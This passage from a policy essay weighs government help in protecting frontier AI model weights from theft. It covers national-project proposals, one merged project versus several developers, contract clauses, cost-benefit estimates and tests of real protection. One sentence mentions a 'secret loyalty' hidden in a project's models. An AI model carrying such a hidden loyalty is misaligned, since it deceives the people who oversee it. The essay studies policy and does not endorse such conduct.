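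CAISI's testing agreements are the main examples of research agreements with AI developers, though their exit terms are apparently not public. Cybersecurity Dive described the 2026 agreements as Washington's biggest effort so far to anticipate security threats from advanced models. Those threats come from the models' abilities, so a developer that also wants help protecting its weights needs to have that help written into the agreement.

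### Contracts, laws and a national project

A classified contract gives a developer access to secrets that it can't get under looser agreements, provided it has a sponsor for its clearances. But the government can normally end the contract for its own convenience, while a developer that stops work early is in breach. A developer that can get threat briefings only by selling to the military should therefore ask for a separate security agreement that continues if the sales contract ends.

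Nuclear power is a useful precedent for a statutory standard. Federal rules describe the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to stop, and inspectors stage mock attacks at least once every three years. But the rules don't require the owner to defend against a foreign government, because that is the state's job. Congress could divide the work of protecting model weights in a similar way. It could require every leading developer to stop criminals and ordinary spy operations, and make named agencies responsible for helping developers defend against the strongest states.

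A law like that would also stop developers from gaining an advantage by neglecting security. But Congress might impose the requirements without providing any help, in which case developers would have to make new concessions and would still face the same threat from spies.

A national project could give the government control over far more than security. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the Defense Production Act might let officials compel developers to take part and reserve the computing power that other projects would need. That could amount to a ban on training leading models elsewhere, although lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far. A developer that left such a project might have nowhere to train its next model.

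The government may find it no easier to leave. According to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), Washington now owns stakes in 40 companies "without an exit strategy". An owner with no plan to sell is unlikely to give up control just because the threat of theft has fallen.

### The case for state-run security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. One of them, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that only governments have the authority and expertise to protect secrets this important. It cites a security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights of human-level AI if this were its top priority, even after a private crash programme. The expert thought that reducing the probability of theft to a single-digit percentage would take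 "more or less, a government project".

That estimate is one unnamed person's judgement, and it applies only if China makes the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner has a better argument that doesn't depend on the estimate. If strict security slowed each American developer by 10%, no developer would want to accept the slowdown alone, but the country would be better off with 90% of its research speed and a lead it could keep than with full speed and no secrets.

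In another essay, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028. It might do this through contracts like those it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without formally nationalising any company. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also thinks elected governments should command such a powerful technology, because a chief executive would not be allowed to command nuclear weapons.

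The most detailed plan from 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is more cautious about government control. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and staff at leading developers. It calls for new data centres in remote areas and a counterintelligence team that actively disrupts foreign spies and rival projects. The plan suggests that the Energy Department oversee it.

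Harris and Harris support a national project, but most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked, including some in government, didn't think the government would run it well from day to day. They therefore want officials to supervise the project and watch its security while AI companies do the research. They also think government clearances take far too long and that good private background checks could do the job better. Their plan would thus leave out two of the concessions that developers most dislike, day-to-day government management and government clearances.

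Recent calls for public ownership have less to do with spies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control such a dangerous technology. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), explains that nationalization means taking the companies without bailing out their owners. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. President Trump has also discussed taking stakes in them, and OpenAI was reportedly considering offering 5% (Masnick, 2026, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*).

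Giving a government equity doesn't by itself protect model weights. If a developer gives up 5% of its equity and calls it part of a security partnership, the agreement should name the security help the developer gets in return.

### The case against a single project

The most careful reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) Forethought finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but guesses that one would be worse because it would concentrate so much power. Outsiders would have less access to the best AI, and no competitor would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty hidden in the project's models.

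Supporters of closer partnership accept that this is a real drawback. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, partly because it could protect secrets better, but acknowledges that the partnership could reduce perhaps four leading projects to one.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block major decisions, along with internal auditors and whistleblower protections. Forethought asks what would make a project with that much power keep obeying its board. Aschenbrenner answers that courts, laws and military traditions have restrained armed forces for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed when first tested.

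Outside companies are one way a democracy restrains its government, though Aschenbrenner is right that company boards are weak protection. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, win part of its case and keep selling to other customers in the meantime. The head of a government project would find that much harder.

A national project could also drive away talent. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at leading American developers are Chinese nationals, whom a secure site would probably exclude. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. These problems may be smaller if private firms do the vetting, but the project would then lose access to the government records that make state vetting worthwhile.

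The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that even partial state ownership leads officials to choose which companies and technical ideas to support. It argues for broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead. Those are a reasonable way to share AI's profits, but they wouldn't give a developer the NSA's knowledge of a foreign spy service.

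### How rivals would react

A national project might provoke the attacks it is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country a monopoly on superintelligence, and that this threat would deter states from seeking one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could lead to war between great powers. They think states would do better to cooperate.

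Harris and Harris reply that a private developer close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction and have weaker defences. They also point out that nobody could hide such a large power supply. This is a fair reply about sabotage, but their plan includes offensive operations against foreign AI projects from the start, and China would have good reason to treat those as attacks.

Public arguments for a race may also make one more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* claims that the essays help create the dangerous world they describe, because officials who treat AI as a contest for national survival will act accordingly. Nobody knows how strong these effects would be. A review of the arguments, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that it is very hard to predict how such advanced AI will affect international relations.

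### One target or four

Suppose four developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 34%. If they merged into one project with the same 10% risk, the chance would fall to 10%.

The merged project would hold the best methods of all four, making it a more attractive target. Forethought thinks its weights would be harder to steal but that spies would also try harder, and can't tell which effect would be larger. On these numbers, the merged project would still be safer unless the extra attacks raised its risk above 34%.

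The government could also help all four developers protect their weights without merging them. If it cut each developer's risk of theft to 6%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 22%. To match the merged project's 10%, it would have to cut each developer's risk to about 2.6%. That would be hard for agencies with few skilled testers to spare, and four isolated networks would cost more than one.

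A single project would probably be better at keeping weights out of foreign hands, but security isn't the only concern. A government that gives several developers the same help, under a common legal standard, could get much of the security benefit while leaving each developer able to object or go to court. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that private companies already supply much of what goes into secret bombers and submarines, so secrecy alone doesn't require the state to take over the industry.

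That compromise would take time, because reaching SL5 could require five years of research, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk. If a government had convincing evidence that a foreign service was about to steal a model that could automate AI research, a temporary move to a government site might be better. Nevo allows for such emergencies in the proposed sprint to SL5. The developer should agree in advance on who can declare an emergency and when the model comes back.

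### Clauses that limit the price

A developer can limit most agreements with six clauses. Some have good precedents in other industries, which makes them easier to ask for.

| Clause | Existing precedent | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive staff don't share what they learn with intelligence collectors | Limits on regulators' use of shared threat data; separate civilian agencies in some countries | An enforceable wall inside the NSA for developers' secrets |
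| Testers use the model without copying its weights | Microsoft's centres where governments inspect source code | A published guarantee for unreleased AI models |
| Only named posts need clearances | Facility clearance rules | The same limit in an agreement only about guarding weights |
| The developer may publish its research | Federal policy on basic research at universities | Firm publication rights for developers that receive secret help |
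| The agreement ends on a set date | The 2015 sharing law; fixed-term contracts | Help and concessions that always end together |
| Outsiders review the arrangement | The British oversight board for Huawei's equipment | Outside review of security help for AI developers |

A separation between defence and spying is the hardest protection to get. The 2015 law limits how regulators may use the information that companies share (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer could ask for a similar promise that nobody will use its network plans to collect intelligence. But the NSA merged its main defensive and spying branches in 2016, before creating a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, so any separation would depend on internal rules that the developer can't check.

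A separate agency is more convincing. Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency grew out of the foreign intelligence service's code office and became independent in 1991. In the United States, a developer could ask the NSA to pass its warnings through CISA, which would talk to the developer's engineers. The warnings might arrive a little later, and CISA would still have to protect whatever the developer told it.

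Microsoft lets governments inspect its source code in special centres, but they can't take a copy away. A developer could do the same with an unreleased model by offering testers a secure room and a connection to its own machines. If a classified test can't work that way, the agreement should say where the copy of the model will be kept, who may use it and when both sides will watch its deletion.

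The list of cleared posts should name jobs, such as head of security and two incident investigators, because a list of people goes out of date when someone leaves. The agency should have to explain in writing why it wants to add a post. Otherwise a developer that agreed to clear five people for briefings could gradually end up needing clearances for its research managers too.

Publication rights vary widely. Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave basic research at universities unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it when control is necessary. Military contractors have less freedom, because a standard Pentagon clause requires them to ask permission at least ten business days before releasing unclassified information about a contract. A developer could accept that notice period if the agency may remove only its own secrets and must approve everything else by the deadline.

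An end date makes an agency justify its access again, but it also means protection can run out at a bad moment. The 2015 law partly addresses this problem by keeping legal protection for information that companies shared before the law expires. An agreement on weights should likewise keep duties of confidentiality and deletion in force after its other terms end.

Britain's oversight of Huawei is a close precedent for outside review. In 2010 the Chinese company opened a centre in Britain where staff with British security clearances examined its equipment. An oversight board later published a report every year, and in 2019 it said that it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. Huawei accepted this scrutiny to keep selling to British phone companies, not in return for protection. But the board showed that outsiders can assess a secret arrangement and publish unfavourable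 findings.

The American ideas for AI are less developed. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have independent research centres assess how the government evaluates models under the June order, and would have NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These steps would make early access fairer, but they wouldn't show developers whether the NSA's help is any good. The reviewers' instructions would have to cover that too.

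### What the help is worth to the company

Before agreeing to concessions, a developer should estimate how much money the government's help would save it each year, by multiplying the reduction in the yearly chance of theft by what a theft would cost. If help cuts the chance from 10% to 6%, and a theft would cost the company $20 billion, the help is worth up to $800 million a year. The company should refuse any set of concessions that would cost it more than that.

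The answer changes a lot with each guess.

| Assumption | Chance without help | Chance with help | Cost of a theft | Most the help is worth each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 6% | $20 billion | $800 million |
| The help barely works | 10% | 9% | $20 billion | $200 million |
| The help works very well | 10% | 2% | $20 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Theft was unlikely anyway | 3% | 1.8% | $20 billion | $240 million |
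| Theft was quite likely | 30% | 18% | $20 billion | $2.4 billion |
| A theft does less damage | 10% | 6% | $5 billion | $200 million |
| A theft does more damage | 10% | 6% | $100 billion | $4 billion |

Nobody has good figures for the chance of theft. Harris and Harris say that employees of leading developers told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both could be true, since thefts can stay secret, but a developer shouldn't treat an anonymous claim as a measured rate.

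If the employees were right, a theft must cost much less than $20 billion. Developers' sales kept growing while the thefts were supposedly happening, perhaps because the thieves studied the models and didn't sell access to them. A negotiator can't reasonably claim both that theft happens all the time and that each theft would ruin the company.

The $20 billion is also hard to justify from the cost of building a model. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so most of the loss would have to come from lost sales. If the model earns $20 billion a year and rivals would catch up in 90 days anyway, losing every customer for those 90 days would cost the company about $5 billion. The help would then be worth about $200 million a year.

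The developer should compare the government's help with the best defences it could buy for itself. If it could cut the risk from 10% to 8% with better vetting and a tighter cap on outbound data, the government would deserve credit only for the fall from 8% to 6%. That would halve the value of the help to $400 million.

Concessions can also make theft more likely. If an agency insists on its own copy of the weights, and this copy adds two percentage points to the yearly risk, it cancels half of the four-point benefit. If the copy adds four points, the developer has made the concession and is no safer than it was without the agency's help.

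A concession can cost a developer more than it gains in return. If each day of delay costs $5 million, 30-day waits before each release would cost about $1.1 billion a year. A developer that accepted them in return for help worth $800 million a year would lose about $300 million annually, before paying for any clearances. If it would have had to accept the waits anyway, their cost isn't part of the price of the agreement.

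An average can also understate the value of protection to a company that couldn't survive a theft. A developer with $15 billion in the bank might sensibly pay more than $800 million to guard against a $20 billion loss, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to claim.

Most importantly, this calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists several examples, including terrorists using a stolen model to make a biological weapon and a state using one to entrench totalitarian rule. Suppose a theft would cost the public $200 billion. Cutting the chance of theft by four percentage points would then be worth $8 billion a year to the public, ten times what it is worth to the company.

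That gap is a good reason for both public money and compulsory standards. A law could set a minimum level of defence, and the public could pay for anything beyond it.

### Telling real protection from paperwork

Five years without a theft would be only weak evidence that a government's help had worked. A developer with a 10% yearly risk of having its weights stolen has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a theft. If the help cut the yearly risk to 6%, that chance would rise to 73%.

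The developer has to measure the help itself, and should agree on the measures before the agreement starts.

| What to record | Signs that protection is real | Signs that only the concessions are |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | They arrive in time to act and contain something new | They repeat press reports or what security companies already sell |
| Attack tests | The agency explains how it got in | The developer learns only that it passed or failed |
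| Fixes | The same attack fails when the testers return | The same weakness appears in every report |
| Staff checks | Answers arrive before people start sensitive work | Staff fill in long forms while the custodians remain unchecked |
| Government access | The agency deletes material on schedule | It keeps asking for more without a security reason |

The developer's own defences determine how early a warning must arrive. If a thief is sending a 2-terabyte file over a 1-megabit connection, a warning on the tenth day arrives after about 5% of the file has been sent. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the thief would finish in 27 minutes, so only a warning before the attack would help. A developer should log when the agency learned of the threat, when it passed the warning on and what the security team did next. The agency may refuse to say when it learned of the threat, but an outside reviewer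 with a security clearance could check that date.

Attack tests give far better evidence than a count of briefings because both sides can repeat them. Suppose testers try ten routes to the weights and eight work. A year later they try the same ten and three work. The yearly chance of theft may not have fallen by the same proportion, since a spy could use an eleventh route. The testers should add a few new routes each year so that the developer can't prepare only for the old ones.

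The numbers of people with clearances, visits by officials and models handed over for review measure what the developer has given. An annual report that contains only those numbers is a bad sign, even if they have all risen. The developer should ask the agency what it would have done differently without each piece of information it received. If the agency can't name anything after a year, the developer should stop sending that information.

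Ending an agreement just because no warning came would be unfair, since there may have been no attack to warn about. But the agency can promise tests and staff checks by a certain date. The developer should therefore have the right to suspend the government's access if the agency misses an agreed test by more than, say, 90 days, or finds a serious weakness and won't explain it. The agency, in turn, should have the right to stop helping if the developer leaves serious weaknesses unfixed, since its testers could be protecting someone else who would act on their findings.
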